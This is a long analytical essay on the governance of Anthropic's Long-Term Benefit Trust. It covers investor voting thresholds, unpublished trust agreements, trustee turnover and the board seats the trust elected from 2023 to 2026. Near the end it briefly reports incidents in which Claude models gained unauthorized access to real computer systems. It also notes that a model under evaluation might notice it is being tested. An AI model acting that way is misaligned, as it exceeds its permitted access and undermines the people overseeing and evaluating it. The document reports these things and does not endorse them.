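Official documents support him. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both investments in 2024 to see whether they amounted to mergers. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had invested $4 billion through two convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into stock. The notes could convert only into non-voting stock, and only in certain circumstances, which the published version omits.

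The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google's investment describes similar notes. Google also owned non-voting shares outright. Jackson (2024), in *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*, reported that Google paid $300 million for a 10% stake in late 2022 and agreed the next year to invest up to $2 billion.

In March 2025, court papers from an American antitrust case against Google showed that it owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%, according to a New York Times report that Gruber (2026) quoted. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. According to Data Center Dynamics, the filings also showed that Google had invested more than $3 billion in total and would lend Anthropic another $750 million through convertible debt that September.

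Anthropic's lawyer, a regulator and a court record are therefore consistent about Amazon and Google. The two investors would have no votes on the trust under the 2024 charter's definition of such a vote. If each had owned just under 15%, they would together have accounted for almost all of the 30 non-voting shares in the example above, before counting the Series B stock.

The charter gives Amazon and Google no direct way to remove the trust, but they have other ways to influence Anthropic. The CMA recorded that Amazon can consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise concerns about them. Google has comparable rights under an October 2022 side letter. Both companies also supply computing power that Anthropic needs to train its models. The CMA noted that such a supply agreement can sometimes give the supplier material influence over a developer that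 depends on it.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had that influence. It did not have to, because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies' share of any UK market was too small to bring the deal within its powers. The investigation is therefore useful evidence about votes, but it does not show that Amazon has little influence over Anthropic.

Investments in Anthropic have grown since then. According to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026), Google committed $10 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, with up to $30 billion more to follow, days after Amazon announced another large investment. At that valuation, the first $10 billion would buy a little under 3% of the company. Axios did not report whether any of the new stock would carry votes. If it did not, the investments would not change each voting stockholder's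 share of the votes, and Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars without bringing anyone closer to the 85%.

A hostile investor could instead try to buy voting stock from existing holders, but this was difficult before the listing. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that its bylaws void any transfer of its stock that the board has not approved, and that it would not recognize the buyer as a stockholder. With a majority of the board, the trust's directors could stop someone from quietly buying enough voting stock to change the trust.

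However, the restriction is in the bylaws, which stockholders can ordinarily amend by a simple majority. It also doesn't suit stock that trades on an exchange. The 2026 listing plan changes who holds the votes, so the vote calculations in this section apply to Anthropic as a private company.

### The unpublished agreements

Stein-Perlman tried to work out who held Anthropic's voting stock but gave up, because only some Series C shares carried votes and he could not tell which investors held them. He still learned enough to soften his view of the Transfer Approval Threshold. In his post he had described it as fairly low until November 2025 and impossible to assess after that, but in the comments on AI Lab Watch he wrote that he now "tentatively" thought it was very reasonable.

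His remaining concern was the Trust Agreement. The charter sets out the rights of the Class T stock, but the Trust Agreement determines who the trustees are, how long they serve and what they may do with the stock. Anyone who could rewrite the agreement could change those terms without amending the charter.

Suppose a supermajority of stockholders used the failsafe to change how trustees are chosen, and then installed five new trustees. The Class T stock would keep all its rights and protections under the charter, but trustees chosen by the stockholders would now hold them. The new trustees would vote that stock to remove the directors their predecessors had elected and elect others.

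How easily stockholders can change the trust depends on whether amending the Trust Agreement also requires the votes of 75% of the board. Morley and colleagues wrote that a "single, harmonized set of processes" covers both the agreement and the charter, which might mean that the board's vote applies to both. But their description of the failsafe mentions only a supermajority of stockholders. If that description is complete, the trust is much easier to change through the agreement than through the charter. If they omitted the board's vote for brevity, the trust is nearly impossible to change against the directors' will, and Anthropic's investors have less protection than the company told them.

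The charter takes its definition of a "Founder" from the Voting Agreement, a contract among stockholders about electing directors, so an outsider cannot be sure whose stock counts in the founders' bloc. The definition might cover all seven co-founders for life, or only those who still work at Anthropic. In the second case, a founder who left after a disagreement over safety would lose the power to help block a change to the trust when he or she was most likely to use it.

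A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post noticed that the Class T stock itself could apparently become subject to the Voting Agreement. The commenter did not know whether it had, or whether the agreement let anybody direct how the trustees vote. A provision letting others direct the trustees' votes would defeat the purpose of the trust. Nobody has produced evidence that one exists, and it would be at odds with everything Anthropic and its lawyers have said in public. But an investor or a founder could benefit from such a provision, and it would not appear in the charter.

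Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement or else show it in confidence to an outsider he trusted, who would then say publicly whether it contained anything worrying. He also wanted Anthropic to promise to disclose major changes to the trust promptly. Anyone can discover an amendment to the charter by requesting the latest version from Delaware, but an amendment to the Trust Agreement could go unnoticed for years.

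### The right to enforce the trust

Stein-Perlman was also alarmed that the company and its large, long-standing stockholders have the right to enforce the Trust Agreement. He said in his first post that he did not know what the lawyers' phrase about this right meant. After reading the charter, he still thought the right sounded like a straightforward way for Anthropic or its investors to subvert the trust.

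A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gave the usual legal explanation that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so someone else must be able to. The commenter was less sure whether that right might extend to dissolving the trust.

Someone independent of Anthropic later told Stein-Perlman that the clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed this but said he had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious.

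The explanation is probably right. Morley and colleagues cite the part of Delaware's trust statute that permits such enforcement, and a right to enforce a contract is ordinarily a right to make people keep to its terms. Stockholders would have to persuade a judge that the trustees had violated the agreement, and disliking a director would not be enough.

The trustees' duty is broad enough for investors to claim a violation over a genuine disagreement. According to Anthropic, the trust must use its powers to ensure that the company "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests against the public's. If the trustees replaced two directors for voting to release a model early, for example, investors could argue that the trustees had ignored stockholders' financial interests. The investors might well lose, but the trustees would spend months defending themselves and might be more cautious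 next time.

One commenter on the AI Lab Watch post wondered whether the agreement might require the trustees to ensure that Anthropic makes a profit. The published descriptions describe a weaker duty, to combine profit with the mission, but the agreement's exact wording would matter a great deal in court.

The minimum holding period suggests that the drafters were worried about investors who buy stock to start a dispute with the company. A reader of the first post described how an activist fund could decide that Anthropic's safety commitments are lowering its value, buy a large stake, force a change of management, and sell when the price rises. A fund has less to gain from this if it must hold the stock for years before it can sue.

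The Transfer Approval Threshold, as Stein-Perlman quoted it, has no equivalent rule. It counts the stock outstanding at the time of the vote, however recently the owner acquired it. As a different remedy, the same reader proposed weighting votes by the square root or the logarithm of each stockholder's holding. With square roots, one investor with 10,000 shares would have 100 votes, while 100 employees with 100 shares each would have 1,000 votes in total for the same amount of stock. As the reader acknowledged, large investors could get around this by dividing their shares among shell companies, so it would need strict limits on transfers.

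### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic did not answer these questions officially. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said he had often asked Anthropic employees to clarify the company's commitments, and that they said they could not and referred him to its official publications. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

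In a later online exchange with critics, an employee denied that Anthropic's executives controlled appointments to the board. He wrote that the trust's stock entitled it to appoint a majority, and that this could change only with the trust's approval or through amendments that would be extremely difficult to pass. His account supports the simpler reading of the conversion clause, in which a large enough vote can override the trust but changes are normally made with the trustees' consent.

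He also disputed TIME's conclusion that the directors chosen by the trust would face the same incentives as everybody else. All directors have the same legal duties, but those the trust appoints are likely to own much less of the company than the chief executive. A critic replied that the article had reassured investors at a convenient time, and that Anthropic had not corrected it. The critic argued that if investors and executives believe the trust is weak, it becomes weaker in practice, whatever its documents provide.

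The employee refused to link to the charter. He said previous commentators had badly misunderstood basic matters, including who held which kind of shares. That may be true, since Stein-Perlman had admitted he could not work out who held which shares. But the charter lists only the classes of stock and their votes. The holders' names are in Anthropic's own records, and the employee did not disclose those names.

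## How trustees are appointed and replaced, and what they need from executives, 2023 to 2026

The Class T votes are only as independent as the trustees who cast them. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen new ones after consulting the company. They also depend on executives for much of what they know about Anthropic. Management can't appoint or dismiss trustees, but it has some influence over who is chosen and what information they receive.

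### How the trust chooses its members

In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as a body of five people who serve one-year terms. It has since treated five as a maximum. Anthropic's board, which included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chose the founding five after a year of searching and interviewing. The board said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Every later trustee was chosen by those five or by trustees they chose in turn.

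The sitting trustees elect new ones. According to Morley and colleagues, they must first consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees could elect a candidate over his objections. But he learns who the candidates are before the vote, and the trustees need his cooperation all year, so they would have to value a candidate highly to quarrel with him over the choice.

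Executives also meet the candidates. When Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine had joined the trust, he said that his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had convinced him that the company took AI's risks seriously. Any candidate would want such conversations before accepting the post, but they also let the executives form an early opinion of the candidate, which the executives can pass on to the trustees.

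The duty to consult the directors matters less than it did in 2023, because the trust can now elect a majority of the board and most of the directors it consults may be its own appointees. The chief executive's view still comes from someone the trust did not appoint.

A trustee who wants to stay needs a new term every year. Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, has served since 2023, so he must have been reappointed at least twice. Short terms let the trust decline to reappoint a member who contributes little, without having to prove misconduct. They also leave trustees less secure than people in other posts that are meant to withstand pressure. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, have terms of up to 14 years, partly so that they can make unpopular decisions without worrying about reappointment.

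How much this matters depends on whether the trustees must also consult the chief executive about renewals. If they must, a trustee who has spent the year opposing him will know that the other trustees are about to ask for his opinion on the renewal. The answer should be in the unpublished Trust Agreement.

### Pay, removal and conflicts of interest

Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, calls them "financially disinterested". Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the arrangements are meant to minimize the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance. That would rule out paying them in stock or options, but not a fixed fee.

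Anthropic did not mention pay when it announced the founding trustees, Fontaine or, later, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Even if pay isn't tied to the stock price, a fee of several hundred thousand dollars a year would give a trustee a reason to want another term, while a small fee would hardly affect someone who already runs a large organization.

Anthropic also did not explain in those announcements how a trustee could lose the post mid-term. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust if someone entitled to sue brings a case. For anything less serious, the other trustees can wait for the term to end, which is never more than a year away.

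The published rule on conflicts covers the trustees' own interest in Anthropic, but it is less clear what it means for the organizations they work for. Three of the five founding trustees ran charities or groups that support charitable work, and Head Topics reports that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Most of that wealth is presumably Anthropic stock, so the amount available to charities depends on the company's value. A trustee whose charity hoped for one of these gifts could own no stock and still have a reason to avoid offending the founders. This is a possible gap in the rule, not evidence that any trustee has been influenced.

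### Eight trustees in three years

Eight people had served on the trust by September 2026, not counting the administrative trustee. The table gives their main post when they joined.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | Still serving | |
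| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 | December 2023 | To prevent possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which researches AI safety | 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global development charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
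| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports effective altruism projects | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a defense and foreign policy research group | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | By August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
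| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve and Nobel laureate in economics | July 2026 | Still serving | |

Anthropic gave the reasons for the first two departures in a statement that Stein-Perlman quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The company added that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". Fontaine joined 18 months after Matheny left.

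Between December 2023 and September 2026 the trust never had five members, and for most of that time it had three, including when it gained the right to elect its second and third directors in 2024. Asianet Newsable, citing a Bloomberg report, said the trust had four members again when Bernanke joined in July 2026, but Cuéllar's departure soon reduced it to three.

The Trust has so few members that, if they decide by simple majority, two people can choose most of the directors of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Head Topics reports that the trustees vote their stock as a unit, so a trustee who disagrees cannot cast part of the vote for someone else, and outsiders could not see the disagreement in the result.

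An Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that a few months is a reasonable time to spend finding the right trustee. This is fair, since a bad trustee could do more damage than an empty seat, but some vacancies have lasted much longer. Each one makes the trust more dependent on Shah, the only founding trustee left and the only current member who was there when the trust chose its first director or when it gained its majority.

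### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

A September 2026 account of Financial Times reporting named only Shah, Bernanke and Fontaine as trustees. Cuéllar was not listed because he had gone to work for Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he had joined the trust. He was due to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to run a research center and a scholarship program. Social Science Space (2026) reported in August that he had started at the center in July but had since stepped down from the trust to join Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed that he would be its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, responsible for policy and relations with governments worldwide. The trust was to choose his successor in the usual way.

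Cuéllar had to leave the trust because an employee cannot be independent of the company. He left within about seven months of joining. When Anthropic announced his new job, it did not say when they began to discuss it, or whether he took part in the trust's decisions in the meantime. It also did not mention a waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company.

Without a waiting period, a trustee can hope for a job at Anthropic. Executives decide whom to hire, and a senior post at a company worth about a trillion dollars could be worth far more than any fee for serving on the trust. A trustee who wanted one would have a reason to be agreeable to executives. The rule against holding stock would not prevent this, because it ends when the trustee leaves. Cuéllar may never have thought about such a job until Anthropic offered it, but the next trustee will know that it is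 possible.

His move also means that an executive now knows how the trustees talk about executives in private. He has heard what each trustee worries about, and perhaps which directors they are unsure of. He still knows this even if he owes the trust a duty to keep it confidential.

The move has some merit, because Anthropic will deal with governments through someone who has thought about the company from the trustees' side, and his responsibilities do not include deciding when a model is safe to release. A ban on hiring former trustees would also make some good candidates less willing to serve. But a one-year waiting period would be a small burden on Anthropic and would remove most of the temptation. Matheny was more cautious in 2023, when he left the trust because of potential conflicts.

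### From AI safety to security and economics

Critics have claimed that the trust's expertise has shifted from AI safety towards security and public affairs. The table partly supports this, but the founding trustees were not mostly AI safety researchers.

Christiano was the only one of the five whose career was in technical AI safety. Matheny led RAND, which has long researched national security, so that field was represented from the beginning. Bahl and Shah came from global health and development. Robinson led an organization in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways of doing good and has put a lot of effort into reducing risks from AI. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published in late 2023, counted at least two trustees with ties to that movement, Christiano and Robinson.

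Both had left by January 2026. The three newcomers since 2023 have been a national security expert, a lawyer with long experience of government, and an economist. Of the three, Cuéllar had the most direct experience of AI policy, having co-led California's working group on advanced AI models, but he stayed for only a few months. In September 2026 the trustees were specialists in global health, national security and economics.

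Since Christiano left in April 2024, no trustee has had a career in technical AI safety research. In October 2026 Anthropic still told investors that the trust was intended to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", almost the same list as in 2023. Shah may have learned a good deal about AI safety in three years, and Fontaine's research group studies AI in military and foreign affairs, but neither is an expert in testing models for dangerous abilities.

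Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came to a similar conclusion. He wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic presents the change as a response to events. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and the trust needed people who understood this. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. These reasons are sensible because models that can affect a national economy raise problems that a safety researcher has no special training to solve.

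These reasons are also close to the ones management would give. Dario Amodei said when welcoming Fontaine that he had long believed democratic countries must keep their lead in responsible AI development, and that Fontaine would strengthen the trust's guidance on this. A trust that adds people whose interests match the chief executive's priorities may give him better advice, but it is less likely to tell him that his priorities are wrong. Bernanke joined a month after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing. A former chair of the Federal Reserve would reassure most investors, whether or not the trustees intended that.

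The lack of a safety researcher among the trustees may matter less than it seems. The trustees' main task is to choose good directors, which requires judgment about people more than knowledge of machine learning. AI safety is also a small field whose best-known researchers often have friends or former colleagues at Anthropic, so someone from outside it, such as a retired central banker, might find it easier to be blunt.

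The lack of expertise matters more when trustees have to judge a technical claim. If Anthropic's staff report that a new model cannot give a beginner much help in making a biological weapon, a specialist would ask how hard the testers tried to get that help out of the model, and whether the model might have noticed it was being tested. A trustee without that background can usefully ask whether anyone independent has checked the result, but still has to rely on whoever answers.

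### What the trustees can learn from the company

According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust Agreement gives the trustees a limited right to request information from Anthropic. The Class T stock adds a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as a sale of control. Otherwise, the trustees rely on the directors they elect, what the company chooses to tell them, and the procedures in its policies.

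Directors are in a stronger position because section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and go to court if the company refuses. Trustees who suspect they are not getting the full story would do well to ask a director they elected to investigate, provided that director is willing and free to share the findings.

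The trustees also get information through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company tests new models for dangerous abilities and what precautions it takes before training or releasing them. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model was far enough below a danger threshold. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust.

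The trustees were promised advance notice of important models and had a right to be heard on the policy, but they had no vote on either. The executives could share a report with them, listen to their objections and still release the model. The promise was also in a company policy, which the board could amend, rather than in the charter.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause AI development if it lacked adequate safety measures. The new version relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers it sees in its models and what it is doing about them. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, claims that the trust can request an outside review of these reports.

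If that is correct, the trustees gained something useful, because an outside reviewer could ask questions that none of the three is qualified to ask and could be accountable to someone other than the staff who wrote the report. But a post by an unfamiliar author is weak evidence of a legal or procedural right, and how useful the right would be depends heavily on details the post does not settle, such as who picks the reviewer and whether Anthropic must delay a release until the review is finished.

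When Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, the trustees also lost a fixed standard for judging management. If the company had continued without the promised safeguards, a trustee could have shown the directors the broken promise without having to convince them of how dangerous the model was. Under the new policy, a trustee who thinks Anthropic should stop has to make the full case for stopping, while the executives arguing the other side know much more about the model.

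If the board followed the old procedure when it approved the rewrite, it consulted the trustees about removing that promise. The trustees at the time were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar; Cuéllar had joined the month before. They may have objected, or agreed that one company pausing alone would achieve little. Knowing what they advised would help a good deal in understanding how the trust works, but their advice did not prevent the change.

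### Advice on Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest claim that the trustees have affected a particular product comes from a 2026 press report, which said they had encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released the model only to a limited group of users that year.

No published rule gives the trustees power over a release, so their encouragement was advice. The company may have taken it seriously, but that doesn't show that the trustees could make management do something it did not want to do. If executives already favored a limited release, the outcome would have been the same without the trustees' support. It would be much better evidence of influence if Anthropic had planned to offer the model to everyone and changed its mind after the trustees objected.

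When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". This sounds stronger than the company's January description of a body that selects directors and gives advice, but the trust's known powers are the same.

### Deference and the backstop

Even strong, honest trustees can defer to management. They have other jobs, while the executives they meet are intelligent, work on these problems all day and seem sincerely worried about them. The executives also had a say in the trustees' appointment, and the company's staff prepare the reports the trustees read. After a few years, a trustee may find it hard to imagine knowing better than the people who write those reports.

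Some critics of Anthropic believe that this has already happened. One wrote online that the trust exercised no meaningful oversight and that the company's leaders had strong control over board appointments. An employee replied that executives may influence the trustees' choice but cannot make it for them. Another critic, after a similar exchange, accepted that the company regularly sends reports to the trustees, but still doubted that the directors the trustees had chosen would ever dismiss a chief executive.

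The employee is right that the trustees are legally free to ignore the executives' advice, but this does not refute the critics' point, because that freedom makes no difference if the trustees always follow the advice.

Anthropic's main defense is that the trustees are a backstop for extreme cases and were never meant to manage the company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that the company wanted stability and did not want to fall apart. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Trustees who second-guessed every release would duplicate this committee's work and would probably do it badly.

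On this view, a trust that rarely intervenes is a sign that things are going well. The trustees choose capable directors, stay informed, and keep their power for the rare case in which the board fails. Frequent intervention would also make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and give stockholders a reason to use the failsafe provisions.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the trustees do too little, but a weaker one to the complaint about information, because trustees who serve as a backstop have to know when they are needed. If the executives and the board were both about to make a terrible mistake, the trustees would probably hear about it from those same people, and would need another, more reliable source.

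In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Knowing whether the trustees heard about this as soon as the executives did, or shortly before the public, would help show how good their access to information is. Anthropic planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incidents independently. It has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators like these could give the trustees the independent source of information they lack, provided they can report to the trustees directly rather than through management.

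Nobody has publicly documented a case of a trustee opposing management. None of the five trustees who left gave a disagreement with the company as the reason. Bahl said she had been impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders treated safety, and Robinson said he was grateful that the company remained in the hands of leaders who cared deeply about its mission. Both statements appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, which was unlikely to include complaints. They are probably sincere, but a trustee who had lost an argument with Dario Amodei might have written something similar.

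Private disagreements may well have happened. Trustees who want to change an executive's mind will usually do better in private than in public, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had listened to its trustees or the trustees had never objected. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a certain point. So far the trustees have not had to test that limit publicly.

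The listing will make it easier for investors to see when the trustees replace a director to change Anthropic's course. American securities rules generally require a listed company to report a director's resignation or removal within four business days, and to disclose the circumstances if the director resigned over a disagreement with the company. These rules cover directors and senior officers but not trustees, so a trustee who resigned in protest would have to decide whether to tell anybody.

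## The directors the trust has chosen, 2024 to 2026

The trustees' main power is to elect directors, and they used it four times between May 2024 and April 2026. The trust could elect a majority of Anthropic's board from November 2024, but the directors it had chosen outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks, in April and May 2026.

### Seats available and seats filled

| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Seats it had filled |
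|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The trust is due to elect its first director | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 4 of 7 (probably) | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
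| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | 4 of 7 | 3 (apparently) |

Kreps, the first director the trust elected, co-founded the data software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, whom the Series A investors had elected, left the board in 2024, and the right to fill his seat passed to the trust that year. The seat stayed empty until Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, took it in May 2025.

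Liddell joined the board in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Anthropic's announcement did not name the trust as having appointed him. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out by elimination that the trust must have appointed him. Stockholders elect three of the seven directors, two by common stock and one by preferred, and other people held those seats.

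Anthropic's next announcement supports the view that the trust appointed Liddell. When Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board on April 14, 2026, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust "now make up a majority of the Board". The board had seven members, so a majority required at least four, and the trust could have had four only if Liddell was one of them.

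Kreps stepped down the next month, after two years on the board. loops guessed that he had a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by October 7.

The trust's fourth seat was probably still empty when Anthropic went public. The prospectus filed on October 26 says that the trust's directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board, which is true whether or not that seat is filled. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which uses a later version of the prospectus, lists the shares insiders held before the offering and names only six directors. One of them held no shares, so a seventh director would probably have been listed even without shares. When trading began on November 19, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) said that the trust's share elects four of the seven directors,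 but did not say whether all four seats were filled.

### From five seats to seven

Anthropic must have added board seats between May 2025 and February 2026, because Hastings filled the last of five seats and Liddell joined as the sixth director. loops reported that by October 2026 the seven seats were divided as follows.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
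| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

One of the two new seats went to the trust and the other to common stockholders, who gained a second director. The trust's share of the seats fell slightly, from three of five (60%) to four of seven (57%). The trust kept its majority, although Stein-Perlman had worried in 2024 that Anthropic might enlarge the board to take it away.

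The extra seat for common stockholders also solved a problem for the company. Under the original plan, one of the seats due to pass to the trust was held by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. By May 2025 Dario Amodei, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings held the other four, so the trust would have had to replace her to put a third person of its own on a board of five. Alternatively, it could have elected her itself, but Anthropic evidently did not count her as the trust's choice, since it dated the trust's majority from Narasimhan's appointment. With seven seats, she could stay as a director elected by common stockholders while the trust filled four others.

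Anthropic has not given this as the reason for the change, but it would explain why the third seat took so long to fill. A director normally stays in office until someone elects a successor, so the existing director stayed while the trust did not use its right to elect one. The delay favored management from November 2024 until the board grew.

Razavi, a general partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, has some influence that the other directors lack because preferred stockholders elected her. An ordinary board majority can issue stock that the charter already authorizes. But if she objects to certain stock issues, such as a new employee option plan, the charter's anti-dilution rules compensate earlier investors when the new stock reduces the value of theirs, at the other stockholders' expense. The charter also used to require either her vote or 61% of the directors for some decisions.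 That rule had been removed by September 2026, although loops thought the unpublished Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave her some powers.

### How one empty seat changes a vote

With all seven seats filled, the trust's directors can win any ordinary vote by four to three if they agree. If one of their seats is empty, they can at most tie three united opponents. The charter in force in October 2026 still let the chief executive break such a tie.

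A tied motion normally fails, because a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors present. The chief executive's extra vote can make a tied motion pass if he supports it. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a model by a month, and the chief executive wants to sign a contract that requires Anthropic to release it on time. Each side puts its proposal to a vote, and the two Amodeis and Razavi vote together.

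| Motion | Four trust directors against three others | Three against three, no tie-break | Three against three, chief executive breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the model | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–3 | Fails, 3–4 |
| Sign the contract | Fails, 3–4 | Fails, 3–3 | Passes, 4–3 |

The empty seat alone is enough to defeat the delay, but without the tie-break the trust's directors could have stopped the contract. Disputes like the one over the delay are probably more common, because executives can do a great deal without asking the board. Directors who want to restrain them usually have to pass a motion, and a tie leaves the executives free to carry on.

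The same arithmetic applied between Liddell's appointment in February 2026 and Narasimhan's in April. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The trust's directors held three of the six votes if Liddell had joined by the time the board approved the change, and two of five if he had not. How each director voted is not public, and all of them may have supported the change.

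Dario Amodei could not break a tie in a vote on his own dismissal as chief executive, but Delaware law does not automatically stop a director with a conflict from casting an ordinary vote. If he, his sister and Razavi all voted against the motion, it would fail three to three. If he and his sister left the room, the trust's three directors could outvote Razavi three to one. If they stayed and abstained, three votes would not be a majority of the six directors present, and he would keep his job.

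Unless the bylaws say otherwise, a board meeting needs a majority of the board's total seats, normally including empty ones. Four directors chosen by the trust could meet without anybody else, but three could not. The trust's directors could also stay away to prevent the chief executive from using his tie-break, since he would have only three directors at the meeting. That might delay a contract for a few days, but doing it repeatedly would be hard to reconcile with their duties to the company.

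Electing someone is a much better remedy for the trustees. They do not have to wait for a stockholder meeting, because the trust is the only holder of Class T stock, which has consisted of a single share since an amendment in September 2026. If they already had a willing candidate and knew a close vote was coming, they might be able to restore the majority in a day.

An empty seat is therefore most dangerous when the trustees do not expect a dispute. They have a right to advance notice of a sale of control and of some transfers of sufficiently capable models, but not of most decisions that could divide the board, so they would often have to rely on one of their directors to warn them.

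### The dispute over delay

Critics have argued that the trust was slow to use its power, and that its right to appoint a majority of the board restrains no one until those directors are seated. The trust's defenders reply that no document set a deadline for the appointments, and that a careful search for a director takes months.

The first part of the reply is mostly right. The charter says when the trust may elect more directors, and the trustees do not break any rule by waiting. The first seat is a partial exception, because the trust was due to elect that director in September 2023.

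Careful searches explain some of the waits better than others. The trust filled its first seat eight months late. It took ten months to use its right to a second seat and about fifteen to use its right to a third. After Kreps left, it apparently went at least six months without replacing him. A search for a director of a company this important could easily take eight months, especially if the best candidates have jobs that create conflicts of interest.

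But the trustees could have started looking for candidates before they had the right to fill a seat. The eight-month countdown to their board majority began in about March 2024, so they could have had candidates ready that November. By May 2026 they also knew from experience how long an appointment could take. loops, who was mainly trying to document the structure, wrote that the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

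The trust's own vacancies probably contributed. For most of this period it had only three members, who all had other jobs and were also looking for new trustees. In October 2026 they appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He may help the search for a director, but he joined with the listing only a month away.

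Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the trust was late in choosing directors. While the trust held one seat, The Information reported that it would control three "at an unspecified future date". The charter already contained the schedule, but Anthropic had not published it, so stockholders and journalists could not easily press the trustees to meet its deadlines.

By waiting, the trustees gave up a year or more in which new directors could have learned what the company's reports leave out and which executives to question. Probably the best defense of the delay is that, from November 2024, the trustees had the legal power to fill two seats at short notice in an emergency, though one of those appointments would have meant replacing Daniela Amodei. But new directors would be of little use on their first day, when they might have to vote against a chief executive they had met that morning.

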